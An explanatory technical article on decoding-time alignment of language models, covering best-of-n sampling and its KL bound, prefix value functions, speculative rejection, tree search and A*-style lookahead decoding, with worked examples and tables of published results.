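# Lookahead, blockwise and tree-search decoding for aligning language models

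## What it means to search over chunks of text

Decoding-time alignment methods steer a language model's output during generation, without retraining the model. A developer chooses an alignment objective, such as harmlessness, helpfulness or a limit on length. A program then has the model generate several candidate pieces of text, scores each one against the objective, and continues only from those that score well. Developers usually align models by fine-tuning them on human preferences before release, but *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) lists several drawbacks of this approach. Objectives differ between users and change over time, every custom objective requires training and maintaining another model, and even a safety-trained model can fail against a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its training). Search at decoding time avoids the retraining but requires extra computation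 for every response.

### Tokens, rewards and a frozen model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

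p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The program commits to each token before generating any later ones. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives this limitation as the motive for methods that look ahead. A response can begin reasonably and still become harmful by the end.

A reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how well the response meets the objective. Developers usually train it on preference data, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a true numerical reward exists when the only evidence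 is pairwise comparisons. The score also has no natural unit. This hardly matters for a method that just picks the highest-scoring candidate, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the winner unchanged. It matters more for methods that add the reward to a log-probability, because the scale determines which term dominates.

Picking among outputs can improve alignment because some of the responses that the language model proposing the text (from here on, the base model) could produce are already good. Suppose a safe answer to some prompt has a 30% chance on any one draw. Four draws then include at least one safe answer with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, and a reward model that scores safe answers above unsafe ones will select it. This changes the distribution of responses the user sees without changing the base model's weights. *RewardBench 2* (2025) accordingly classes this kind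 of selection as a way of using compute at inference time, although papers often use it as a baseline for training methods. Selection cannot return a response the base model never proposes, and a response with a one-in-a-million chance takes about a million draws to find.

Alignment researchers usually state the goal as a trade. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) puts it as maximising expected reward while keeping the KL divergence from the base model under a fixed limit. KL divergence measures how far the search has shifted the distribution of outputs: take the probability of a response under the search, divide by its probability under the base model, take the logarithm, and average over the responses that the search returns. It is zero when the two distributions match. The distribution that makes the best trade has a known form,

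π*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the reward and β sets how much the base model's own preferences count. A small β lets reward dominate. Reinforcement learning approximates this distribution by changing the weights, and search approximates it by choosing among samples.

### Best-of-n and its KL bound

The simplest such search is best-of-n: draw n complete responses independently from the base model, score each with the reward model, and return the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most

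log n − (n−1)/n,

with natural logarithms. The formula follows from a short argument. Rank all possible responses by reward and give each one its percentile u under the base model, so that a single draw has u uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio between the two distributions. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and that last average is −1/n.

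The bound on divergence is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636 for n = 4 and 3.912 − 0.980 = 2.932 for n = 50. Taking 12.5 times as many samples therefore increases the bound less than fivefold.

For several years papers quoted the formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if a fair coin earns reward 1 for heads and 0 for tails, best-of-4 returns tails one time in sixteen. The true divergence is then 0.459, while the formula gives 0.636. As n grows, the coin's divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, but the formula grows without limit. The two differ because the percentile argument assumes that responses form a continuum, while a coin has only two outcomes. The formula is close to exact for long answers, where each possible response is very improbable, but loose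 for prompts with one dominant reply. For "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found a considerable gap by n of about 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats a fresh draw from the base model. It is at most n/(n+1), because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the n candidates to score highest. That limit is 80% for n = 4 and 98% for n = 50. These win rates are measured with the same reward model used to select the response. If that model has blind spots, a larger n finds more responses that exploit them, a problem called reward hacking. Earlier theory had found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that it is nonetheless optimal for win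 rate when n is well tuned and the reward model mostly agrees with the true preferences on pairs of typical responses, so it is a strong baseline for more elaborate methods.

Best-of-n wastes compute because it finishes every response, including those that went wrong in the first sentence. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of n between 4 and 128, and note that matching the best fine-tuned models may require an n of 1,000 to 60,000.

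### The value function

The remedy is to judge responses before they are complete, which takes a score for a prefix, the part of a response generated so far. The natural candidate is the value function. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define it as the expected final reward if the base model completes the prefix:

V(x, prefix) = average of r(x, full response) over completions drawn from the base model.

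A toy calculation shows how much computation such a score could save. Suppose a response has ten blocks, each with a one-half chance of being acceptable whatever came before, and is good only if all ten are acceptable. Sampling whole responses until one is good takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 blocks. With an exact value function, the program can check each block as it arrives and resample the bad ones, which takes an average of two attempts per block, or 20 blocks in all. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, with exact values, step-by-step selection can take exponentially less computation than selection among whole responses.

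Exact values would also determine how strongly to favour each continuation. Mudgal and colleagues show that, for a token-by-token version of the trade between reward and KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each token's base probability by exp(λV), where V is the value of the prefix with that token added and λ sets the strength of the steering. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that sampling exactly from the whole-response target π* above requires the average of exp(r/β) over completions, which differs from the average of r. Take β = 1 and two prefixes. Every completion of prefix A earns 1, while completions of prefix B earn 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have value 1, but the average of exp(r) is 2.72 for A and 4.19 for B. A program that will keep sampling and selecting should prefer B, since it may find a completion that earns 2. "Ideal prefix score" therefore means the plain value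 function for expected reward under the base model, and the average of exp(r/β) for exact sampling.

Neither is available in practice, because the average runs over every possible completion, and the number of completions grows exponentially with length. One could in principle estimate the average by sampling some completions at each step, but *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) rejects this as requiring too much computation and trains a predictor instead. Every method below uses some substitute.

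### One loop, five settings

With a prefix score in hand, the methods share one loop. The program proposes continuations of the prefixes it holds, scores them, keeps some, and repeats until it has complete responses to choose from. Welleck and colleagues describe the same cycle in mathematical reasoning and theorem proving, where the unit is a step of a proof. Five settings fix a particular method:

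- Block length (M) is the number of tokens the program generates before it makes a choice.
- Candidates per block (n) is the number of continuations it draws from each prefix.
- Beams kept is the number of prefixes that stay alive after the choice.
- Lookahead length (l) is the number of further tokens it generates only to improve the score, and then discards.
- The pruning rule decides which candidates stop early, and when.

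Three systems recur in the table. DeAL scores each possible next token by looking ahead. TreeBoN (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) grows a tree of partial responses. Speculative rejection (Sun and colleagues) starts a very large batch of responses and discards some of them during generation.

| Method | Block length | Candidates per block | Beams kept | Lookahead | Pruning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
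| Best-of-n | Whole response | n | 1, at the end | None | None before completion |
| Token-by-token guidance | 1 token | Whole vocabulary, or the k likeliest tokens | 1 | None | None: reweight the probabilities and sample |
| Blockwise best-of-n | M tokens | n | 1 | None | Drop all but the top block |
| DeAL | 1 token | k likeliest tokens (5 or 10) | 1 | l tokens (32) | Drop all but the top token |
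| TreeBoN | Maximum length ÷ number of layers (4) | 4 per kept prefix, after 128 initial candidates | 32 | None | Drop the lowest three quarters after each layer |
| Speculative rejection | Until GPU memory runs short | 1 per survivor | Thousands at first, then fewer | None | Drop the lowest-scoring fraction α |

The DeAL figures come from its keyword and length tests, and the TreeBoN figures are its defaults. Both sets of experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards.

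Token-by-token guidance fits the loop least well, because it usually samples a token where the other methods pick the best candidate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) scores a token by its log-probability plus a weight times the reward of the prefix it would create. DeAL's formula has the same two parts but applies the reward to text l tokens further on.

Other papers also connect these methods. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) treats token-level and segment-level methods as best-of-n and rejection sampling at different granularities, and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) classes reward-guided beam search as a case of tree-structured best-of-n. Qiu and colleagues claim that early rejection is a special case of their tree search, with two layers and one child per prefix. But their pseudocode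 sets the number of prefixes kept to N divided by the number of children, so with one child it keeps all N and rejects nothing. The claim holds if the number of prefixes kept, or beams, is set separately, as it is in the table.

### One step with four candidates

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest by the front door, and the objective is a helpful answer that will not injure anyone. The base model proposes four opening blocks. The scores here are invented and run from 0 to 1.

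| Candidate block | Score now | Lookahead text | Score with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Wait until dusk, when the wasps are" | 0.6 | "slow, then set light to the nest" | 0.2 |
| B: "Call a pest controller, who can remove" | 0.7 | "it safely, often the same day" | 0.8 |
| C: "Some people pour petrol in, but that" | 0.1 | "can start a fire, so call a professional" | 0.7 |
| D: "Leave it alone if you can, because" | 0.5 | "the colony will die off in winter" | 0.6 |

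Without lookahead, blockwise best-of-4 keeps B, a two-beam search keeps B and A, and a rule that drops the lowest-scoring quarter removes C immediately. With lookahead, B still ranks first, but C replaces A in second place because A's continuation turns dangerous and C's turns into a warning. The two-beam search then keeps B and C.

A single continuation is weak evidence of a block's value, though. If four in five completions of A were safe and earned 0.9, and the fifth earned 0.1, A's value would be 0.74, but the lookahead would have sampled a bad completion. After selecting the blocks to keep, the program discards the lookahead text, appends each surviving block to its prefix, and samples new candidates from there.

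## Choosing a score for an unfinished response

Developers can't compute the exact value function in practice, so they have to pick a substitute. The substitute can be inaccurate and still work, because the program uses it only to rank candidates. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) makes this point about coding agents, where a judge model scores unfinished runs. The judge's score may be wrong by any amount, provided the error is the same for every candidate on the same task. If a reward model scores every fragment two points too low, the ranking doesn't change, but if it takes two points off only the fragments that stop mid-sentence, it may rank the wrong candidate first.

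The right ranking of prefixes depends on what the program does next, as the two prefixes of equal value showed. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the value function is the optimal score when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes scoring a prefix by the reward of its best possible completion. That score suits a program only if it has enough samples left to find this completion.

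### What each kind of score needs and costs

The simplest choice is to score the fragment with the reward model that will later score the finished response. This needs no new model and takes one reward-model call per candidate, so the total depends on how often the program scores candidates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, counted 5,120 reward-model calls per response for methods that score every candidate token, and about 39 for their own method, which scores a segment at a time. Reward models are often about as large as the base model, so these calls take a lot of compute.

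Developers train ordinary reward models on complete responses, and this training does not determine how the models score unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit its training data and still assign arbitrary scores to prefixes. In the paper's extreme example, the model scores every prefix zero and only the finished text correctly, so the search has no guidance until the last token. The theorem does not show how badly real reward models score prefixes.

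Li and colleagues found that reward models give longer prefixes higher scores on average, so a program should compare candidates of equal length or raise its threshold as the text grows. Qiu and colleagues tracked the score of an answer about statistical variance sentence by sentence. The score fell by 6.13 points at "you can use the following formula:" and rose by 4.12 two lines later, when the answer began to define the symbols. A program that compared candidates at the colon could easily have discarded a good explanation.

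A value function avoids the mismatch because it is trained to score prefixes. Running it takes little compute, since each candidate needs only one call to a scorer that can be much smaller than the base model. But training it usually requires many completions from the base model, and strictly speaking it is valid only for that base model and that reward. A developer who changes the objective has to train another one, which gives up some of the flexibility that made decoding-time alignment attractive. Li and colleagues argue that the extra model is unnecessary if the program splits the response only at natural breaks in meaning, where they find that an ordinary reward model approximates the value function.

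Process reward models come from work on mathematical reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines them as models that score each step of a solution, whereas outcome reward models score the whole response. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) interprets the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. Under that interpretation, a process reward model is a value function for a reward that is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training one requires labels for individual steps, and *FunPRM* (2026) calls human labelling prohibitively expensive at scale. The usual alternative is to sample completions and count how many reach the known answer, but harmlessness has no known answer to compare them with.

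Papers also use the term "process reward model" loosely. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* calls all its scorers process reward models, but its harmlessness scorer is a general-purpose preference model with 0.3 billion parameters. This comparison treats it as an ordinary reward model applied to partial responses.

A fourth option needs no separate reward model. It compares a tuned language model with the untuned version of the same model and adds up, over the tokens of the prefix,

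log [p_tuned(token | text so far) / p_untuned(token | text so far)].

The sum is high when tuning has made the text more likely. To compute it, the program must run a well-tuned model and its untuned starting point over every candidate, although it already has the base model's probabilities if that model is one of the pair. Qiu and colleagues, who use a weighted version of this score, acknowledge that it can compare only responses of the same length. This limitation affected their results. When they used the plain log-ratio to choose among complete responses, it won 65% of comparisons against ordinary best-of-n at a maximum length of 192 tokens, but only 39% at 768.

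Finally, the program can complete the fragment and have the reward model score the full response, which is what it was trained to do. The average score over enough completions converges on the value function, but generating them takes many tokens. For a 128-token response built in four blocks of 32, with 30 candidates per block, the search itself generates 3,840 tokens. One completion per candidate adds 30 × (96 + 64 + 32) = 5,760 more, and eight completions add 46,080. Looking ahead by only a few tokens is a compromise that generates fewer tokens. *ReARTeR* (2025) found process reward models less accurate at early reasoning steps, and notes that lookahead reduces this bias but adds considerable variance.

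If a response must not contain a certain word and the prefix already contains it, no continuation can fix the failure, so the prefix can be safely discarded. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* points out that only checks of this kind make pruning safe, and that learned scores generally offer no such guarantee. A developer with a hard rule like this should check it separately and use the learned score to rank the prefixes that pass.

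Direct comparisons between the scores are scarce, and the two most relevant ones disagree. Qiu and colleagues ran the same tree search with different scores and had GPT-4 compare the results with best-of-128. When an ordinary reward model scored the fragments, the search won between 50.5% and 53% of comparisons, depending on length. With the weighted log-ratio it won 63.6% at 192 tokens, but its win rate fell with length, to 51.3% at 768 tokens. The weighting made little difference at 384 tokens, where the search won 62.1% with it and 61.5% with the plain log-ratio. Dividing by the untuned model's probabilities mattered much more, since the search won only 21.7% when it used the tuned model's probabilities alone.

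Li and colleagues found the reverse on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. An ordinary reward model, applied at breaks in meaning, scored fragments more accurately than either the weighted log-ratio or the language model's evaluation of its own text. Each group found that the score in its own method was best. The ordinary reward model is still the sensible starting point because it is already available, but only if its scores for fragments predict its scores for finished responses.

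### Do partial scores predict final ones?

Sun and colleagues built speculative rejection on the belief that a response's partial score helps predict its final score. They drew 1,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to one prompt, which asked for the best way to hack into a bank account, and scored each response at token 256 and again when complete. The two scores showed a substantial correlation. The response with the highest final score, a refusal, scored 2.92 at token 256 and 8.19 at the end. A response that began to explain how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at token 256 would have kept the best response and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That cutoff can't be known until the responses are complete, so the figure is a best case for one prompt. An appendix extends the analysis to 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general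 instructions, and plots the correlations but doesn't give their values.

Qiu and colleagues say the assumption "does not hold". They also used a single AlpacaFarm prompt, with responses of up to 192 tokens, and scored prefixes at one third of the full length. These scores had "barely any correlation" with the final score. The correlation was slightly stronger for prefixes that ended at a break in meaning, but still very weak. This appendix, too, has scatter plots but no correlation coefficients.

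Of the three appendices central to the dispute, only the one in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* gives numbers. Over 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the Pearson correlation between partial and final reward rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means that the partial scores put 71% of pairs in their final order, and 0.84 means 92%. The experiments used four blocks of 32 tokens, so three quarters of the response has been generated by the end of the third block.

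Other studies report both stronger and weaker results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the reward of the first 100 tokens and that of the full response. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, found correlations above 0.9 after only 64 tokens, but with the score at the end of a reasoning step, which comes much sooner than the end of a response. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, used pairs of responses that people had already ranked and measured how often a reward model gave the preferred response's prefix the higher score. It did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

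| Study | Prompts | Scorer | Cut | Agreement with the final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | One harmful request | Mistral-7B reward model | Token 256 | Substantial |
| Qiu and colleagues | One from AlpacaFarm | Llama-7B reward model | One third, at most 64 tokens | Barely any |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | 50 from HH-RLHF | DeBERTa preference model | Blocks 1 and 3 of 4 | Pearson 0.51 and 0.97; tau 0.42 and 0.84 |
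| Li and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Llama-7B reward model | Breaks in meaning | Strong, rising with length |
| *InCo-DPO* | UltraFeedback, five responses each | ArmoRM | Token 100 | 0.81 |
| Cheshmi and colleagues | Mathematics | Process reward models | 32 and 64 tokens into a step | Above 0.78 and above 0.9, within the step |
| Xie and colleagues | HH-RLHF pairs | Ordinary reward models | 5 and 50 tokens | 57% and 60% of pairs |

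Length explains part of the disagreement. Cheshmi and colleagues offer a baseline that assumes the final reward is a sum of L independent contributions, one per token and all with the same variance, and the partial reward is the sum of the first t. The two sums share t terms, so their correlation is √(t/L), which is 0.50 a quarter of the way through the response and 0.87 at three quarters. The first-block figure in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, 0.51, matches this baseline almost exactly, and the third-block figure is above it. A score that only matches the baseline measures the existing text well but contains no information about what comes next.

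The same baseline predicts 0.58 at one third of the length, where Qiu and colleagues found almost nothing, so relative length alone cannot explain the results. Absolute length may also matter. Qiu and colleagues used prefixes of at most 64 tokens, while Sun and colleagues gave the reward model 256 tokens to score.

The reward model is a weaker explanation for the disagreement, because Qiu and colleagues followed the setup of Li and colleagues, with a Llama-7B reward model and the same kind of segmentation, and reached the opposite conclusion. But reward models differ in how early they separate good text from bad. Xie and colleagues found that UltraRM-13B reached 63% of its maximum score gap between paired responses by token 15, while a smaller DeBERTa model needed 35 tokens for a comparable result.

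The prompts probably account for much of the rest. Responses to a request for help with hacking split into refusals and instructions in the first sentence, and a reward model can easily tell these apart. A harmless factual question may produce dozens of similar openings whose quality depends on details that come later, so no scorer can rank them yet. Xie and colleagues had strong language models compare the prefixes in place of human judges. The models' choices matched the eventual preference less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50.

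Pooling prompts can also inflate a correlation, because some prompts attract high scores for almost any response and others attract low ones. Suppose differences between prompts account for three quarters of the variance in both partial and final scores, while within each prompt the two scores are unrelated. The pooled correlation is then 0.75, yet the partial score is useless for choosing between responses to the same prompt. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* does not specify whether it pooled its 50 prompts. *InCo-DPO* appears to have pooled, and it also kept responses shorter than 100 tokens, whose partial and final scores are identical by construction. The single-prompt studies avoid this problem, but results from one prompt are a poor guide to results from another. None of these studies varied length, reward model and prompts one at a time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

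### Testing a score before using it

A developer can settle the question for a particular system at modest cost:

1. Collect about 100 prompts like those the system will receive, and sample 32 complete responses to each with the intended base model and settings.
2. Cut every response at each point where the search would make a choice. Leave out responses that ended before the cut.
3. Score the prefixes with the proposed prefix score and the complete responses with the final reward model.
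4. Compute Kendall's tau separately for each prompt and each cut, then look at the spread across prompts as well as the average.
5. Count how often the response with the highest final reward would have survived the planned cut. If the search keeps a quarter of its candidates, a random score would save the winner 25% of the time.

With three cuts, this takes 9,600 prefix scores and no generation beyond an ordinary best-of-32 run. If tau is near zero at the first cut, the developer can move the cut later, try another score, or keep more candidates there.

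The test overestimates how well a score ranks candidates at the later cuts of a search that keeps only one prefix. By the third block, all the candidates share their first two blocks, so the score has to distinguish texts that differ only in the newest block. In the 128-token example, the baseline correlation at the third block is 0.87 for independent responses but √(32/64), or 0.71, for candidates with the same first 64 tokens. A better test for those cuts is to fix a prefix, sample several next blocks from it, complete each one, and measure tau within that group.

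## How A*-style lookahead works on text

Scoring a partial response by generating a little further is an old idea in search. Papers that apply it to language models usually name it after A* (pronounced "A-star"), a route-finding algorithm published in 1968 that has been proven to find the best route. The text versions use the same scoring formula, but the proof doesn't apply to them, so their results depend on how well a short lookahead predicts the rest of the response.

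### A* on a small graph

A* looks for the cheapest route from a start to a goal through a network of points, where every link has a cost. It maintains a frontier, the list of partial routes that it has found but not yet extended. For each one it computes

f = g + h,

where g is the cost of the partial route so far and h is a heuristic, an estimate of the cost still to come. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the destination. A* removes the partial route with the lowest f from the frontier, extends it along every available link, puts the extensions back and repeats. It stops when the route it removes ends at the goal.

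Suppose moving from the start to point P costs 1 and moving to point Q costs 3. Reaching the goal costs another 6 from P and another 2 from Q. The route through Q has the lowest total cost, 5 compared with 7 through P, although the first step to P costs less. Let h, the estimate of the remaining cost, be 3 at P and 2 at Q, so that neither estimate is too high.

| Step | Route removed | Frontier afterwards, with f |
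|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | P: 1 + 3 = 4. Q: 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 2 | P | Q: 5. Goal through P: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 3 | Q | Goal through Q: 5 + 0 = 5. Goal through P: 7 |
| 4 | Goal through Q | A* stops with a route that costs 5 |

A* follows the worse route through P first, but Q is still in the frontier, so A* can go back to it. If h at Q were 5 instead of 2, Q's f would be 8, and A* would remove the goal through P, with an f of 7, before extending Q. It would then return the worse route. Overestimating the remaining cost can make A* miss the best route, whereas underestimating it can only make the search take longer. A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining cost is called admissible.

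An admissible heuristic is enough for A* to return a lowest-cost route. Suppose A* is about to return a route with a higher cost. The lowest-cost route is unfinished, so its first part is still in the frontier. The g of that part is its cost so far, and its h is at most the cost that remains, so its f is at most the total cost of the lowest-cost route. That is lower than the f of the route A* is about to return, so A* would have removed the partial route from the frontier first.

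A* works well where someone can write down an informative admissible heuristic. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) runs A* on a board puzzle with the Manhattan distance as h, which adds up the horizontal and vertical steps between pieces and their target squares. If each move shifts one piece by one square, this sum can't exceed the number of moves left. When a language model also prunes the queue, the search still finds optimal plans, with traces about 36% shorter than plain A*'s. Nobody has a comparably informative bound on how harmless a half-written answer will turn out to be.

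### Carrying the formula over to text

In text generation, the points are prefixes, a link adds one token, and the goal is any text that ends with the end-of-sequence token. The natural cost of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a cost of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a cost of 4.61. These costs are never negative, and their sum along the route is the negative log-probability of the whole text. The network is a tree because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix.

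With these costs alone, A* would look for the most probable text. Alignment needs a term for the objective, so decoders usually flip the signs and pick the candidate with the highest

score = log p(prefix) + λ · h(prefix plus lookahead),

where h now estimates how well the finished text will meet the objective, and λ sets how much that counts. Huang and colleagues point out this reversal in DeAL, where a higher h is better. With the signs flipped, an admissible h is one that never underestimates the best score still available.

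### NeuroLogic A\*esque decoding

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) applies this formula to text that must include or avoid certain words. The user writes the requirements as a set of clauses in conjunctive normal form. Each clause lists one or more alternatives, and the text must meet at least one from every clause. A medical chatbot might require (contains "doctor" or contains "pharmacist") and (does not contain "double the dose").

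The A*-style method builds on an earlier decoder, NeuroLogic, which is a form of beam search. At each step, NeuroLogic extends every kept prefix with every token in the vocabulary and discards candidates that violate a constraint clause. It then sorts the rest into groups to preserve variety and keeps high-scoring candidates from each group. The score is the log-probability plus some credit for a required phrase in progress. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the text ends in "an apple", the candidate earns half the credit. This credit does not help with a keyword that is still several words away.

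The lookahead version continues each candidate for l more tokens. At every position in that continuation, the program looks up the probability that the base model would write the required phrase there, and it keeps the highest of these probabilities. The score becomes

log p(prefix) + λ₁ · (fraction of the phrase written) + λ₂ · log(highest probability of the phrase in the lookahead).

The score can distinguish a candidate that makes a required phrase fairly likely from one that makes it very unlikely, even if the phrase appears in neither lookahead continuation. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that must include "snow", where the next word could be "summer" or "winter". In a version with invented numbers, the model gives "summer" a probability of 0.5 and "winter" 0.3, and the highest probability of "snow" in the lookahead is 0.01 after "summer" and 0.4 after "winter". With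 λ₂ at 0.25 and no phrase in progress, "summer" scores −0.69 − 1.15 = −1.84 and "winter" scores −1.20 − 0.23 = −1.43, so the search picks "winter" even though it is the less probable next word.

If several constraints are still unmet, the formula takes the maximum over them. This maximum reflects only the constraint that is easiest to meet next, so a candidate that makes one keyword very likely can still score well even if it rules out two others.

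Lu and colleagues compared several ways to generate the lookahead:

- Greedy lookahead writes a single continuation and always takes the most probable token.
- Soft lookahead also follows a single path, but feeds the model a probability-weighted average of token representations at each step. It brought slight gains over greedy, and only with a carefully chosen temperature.
- Beam lookahead runs a beam search for l steps and returns several probable continuations. On the keyword task, widening this beam helped up to 11.
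- Sampled lookahead draws several continuations at random. More samples helped up to a point.

When there are several continuations, the program scores the candidate by the best one. That is more optimistic than the value function's average.

The experiments covered four constrained tasks and mostly used GPT-2, a model from 2019. The table compares NeuroLogic with and without greedy lookahead. BLEU measures overlap with reference texts, and the human ratings use a three-point scale.

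| Task and model | Constraints met (%) | BLEU | Overall human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from keywords, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.7 → 97.8 | 26.7 → 28.2 | 2.50 → 2.59 |
| Sentence from keywords, GPT-2 as released | 96.7 → 97.1 | 24.7 → 28.6 | 2.50 → 2.70 |
| Translation with required terms, Marian MT | 97.1 → 97.2 | 33.4 → 33.7 | Not rated |
| Text from a data table, GPT-2 tuned on 0.1% of the data | 97.6 → 100.0 | 47.6 → 49.2 | Not rated |
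| Question from keywords, GPT-2 as released | 90.6 → 100.0 | 11.2 → 14.7 | 2.51 → 2.76 |

The older decoder already met nearly every constraint in the first three rows, so lookahead mostly improved the wording there. It greatly improved constraint satisfaction only for questions, where the model had no training on the task and the formula covered grammar as well as keywords. The gain in translation was smaller. On the 36 sentences with two or more required terms, a smaller translation model used 96.5% of the terms with lookahead and 93.7% without. Lookahead increased the time per sentence about ninefold.

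On the keyword task with the fine-tuned model, the greedy, beam and sampled lookahead variants received overall ratings between 2.58 and 2.60. Three workers rated each of 100 examples, and with that sample a gap of 0.02 is too small to show that any variant is better. Greedy lookahead is the sensible default because it was the fastest.

Lu and colleagues also tried lookahead without constraints, on short stories, using the log-probability of the continuation as the heuristic. Beam lookahead raised the overall rating of beam search from 2.32 to 2.63, and greedy lookahead raised that of top-k sampling (which draws from the k most likely tokens) from 2.15 to 2.47. They suspect that lookahead works best when it resembles the way the decoder will write the rest of the text. That is plausible, but the sampling result supports it only weakly, because sampled lookahead resembles top-k sampling more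 closely than greedy lookahead does and scored slightly lower, at 2.44.

### Which guarantees fail

Lookahead heuristics of this kind are not admissible, because they can underestimate the best available score and A*'s optimality proof requires that they never do. In the story version, if the lookahead runs to the end of the text and λ is 1, the heuristic underestimates that score whenever greedy generation misses the best continuation. A shorter lookahead pushes the estimate upward, because it omits the log-probabilities of later tokens, which can only lower the score.

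Any objective with a maximum score has an admissible heuristic. The program can assign every prefix that maximum until the text irreversibly breaks a rule. But then all prefixes that haven't broken a rule get the same h, so the heuristic doesn't help the search choose which one to extend.

The number of possible texts is a separate obstacle. Huang and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at about 30,000 tokens, which allows 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ texts of 20 tokens. A* doesn't have to examine them all, but without a heuristic it must extend every prefix more probable than the best complete text. The probabilities of all prefixes of one length sum to at most 1, so if the best text has probability p, at most 1/p prefixes of each length can be more probable than that text. For a 100-token text in which every token has probability 0.8, that limit is about 5 billion prefixes per length.

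Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, prove that no decoder limited to querying next-token probabilities can find the most probable text for every distribution in polynomial time. In their hard case, all tokens are equally likely. Real models are far more predictable, so the theorem doesn't show how badly decoders do on ordinary prompts.

Decoders therefore discard most prefixes, so they lose the guarantee even when the heuristic is admissible. In the small graph, a program that kept only one partial route would choose P, because its f of 4 is lower than Q's 5, and finish with a route that costs 7. DeAL calls its method A* search, but in its experiments it likewise commits to one token at a time. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists beam search and A* as separate algorithms. These lookahead decoders are closer to beam search with a better score than to A*.

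*Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) presents beam search and A* as versions of one algorithm with four choices: the order in which to extend prefixes, when to stop, how many prefixes of each length to allow, and which heuristic to use. With an unlimited number of prefixes and an admissible heuristic, the algorithm is A*. Best-first beam search allows only k prefixes of each length, uses no heuristic, and always extends the highest-scoring prefix, whatever its length.

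The algorithm returns the same texts as ordinary beam search, because log-probability can only fall as a text grows. Once it has extended k prefixes of some length, it can drop all shorter ones, since none of their continuations would enter the beam. For the same reason, the first complete text to reach the front of the queue is the one beam search would have ranked first. On a German–English translation task, the algorithm cut the average number of model calls per sentence from 229 to 169 with a beam of 10, and from 9,770 to 1,168 with a beam of 500.

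Adding a heuristic, even an admissible one, breaks this equivalence because it can remove a prefix that would otherwise have stayed on the beam. The equivalence also fails if the score can rise as text is added. Reward-model scores go up and down as a response grows, so a prefix that trails a finished response may later overtake it. For scores with a known upper bound, Meister and colleagues fix this by using no heuristic and searching until no prefix in the queue could still beat the best finished text.

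| Guarantee | What it requires | Why lookahead decoders lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The result has the highest possible score | An admissible heuristic and a full frontier | They have neither |
| The search finds a text that meets the constraints if one exists | A frontier that keeps every prefix that could still succeed | Pruning can remove all of them |
| The first complete text to reach the front of the queue is the best | Scores that can't rise above their estimate | A later token can raise the reward |
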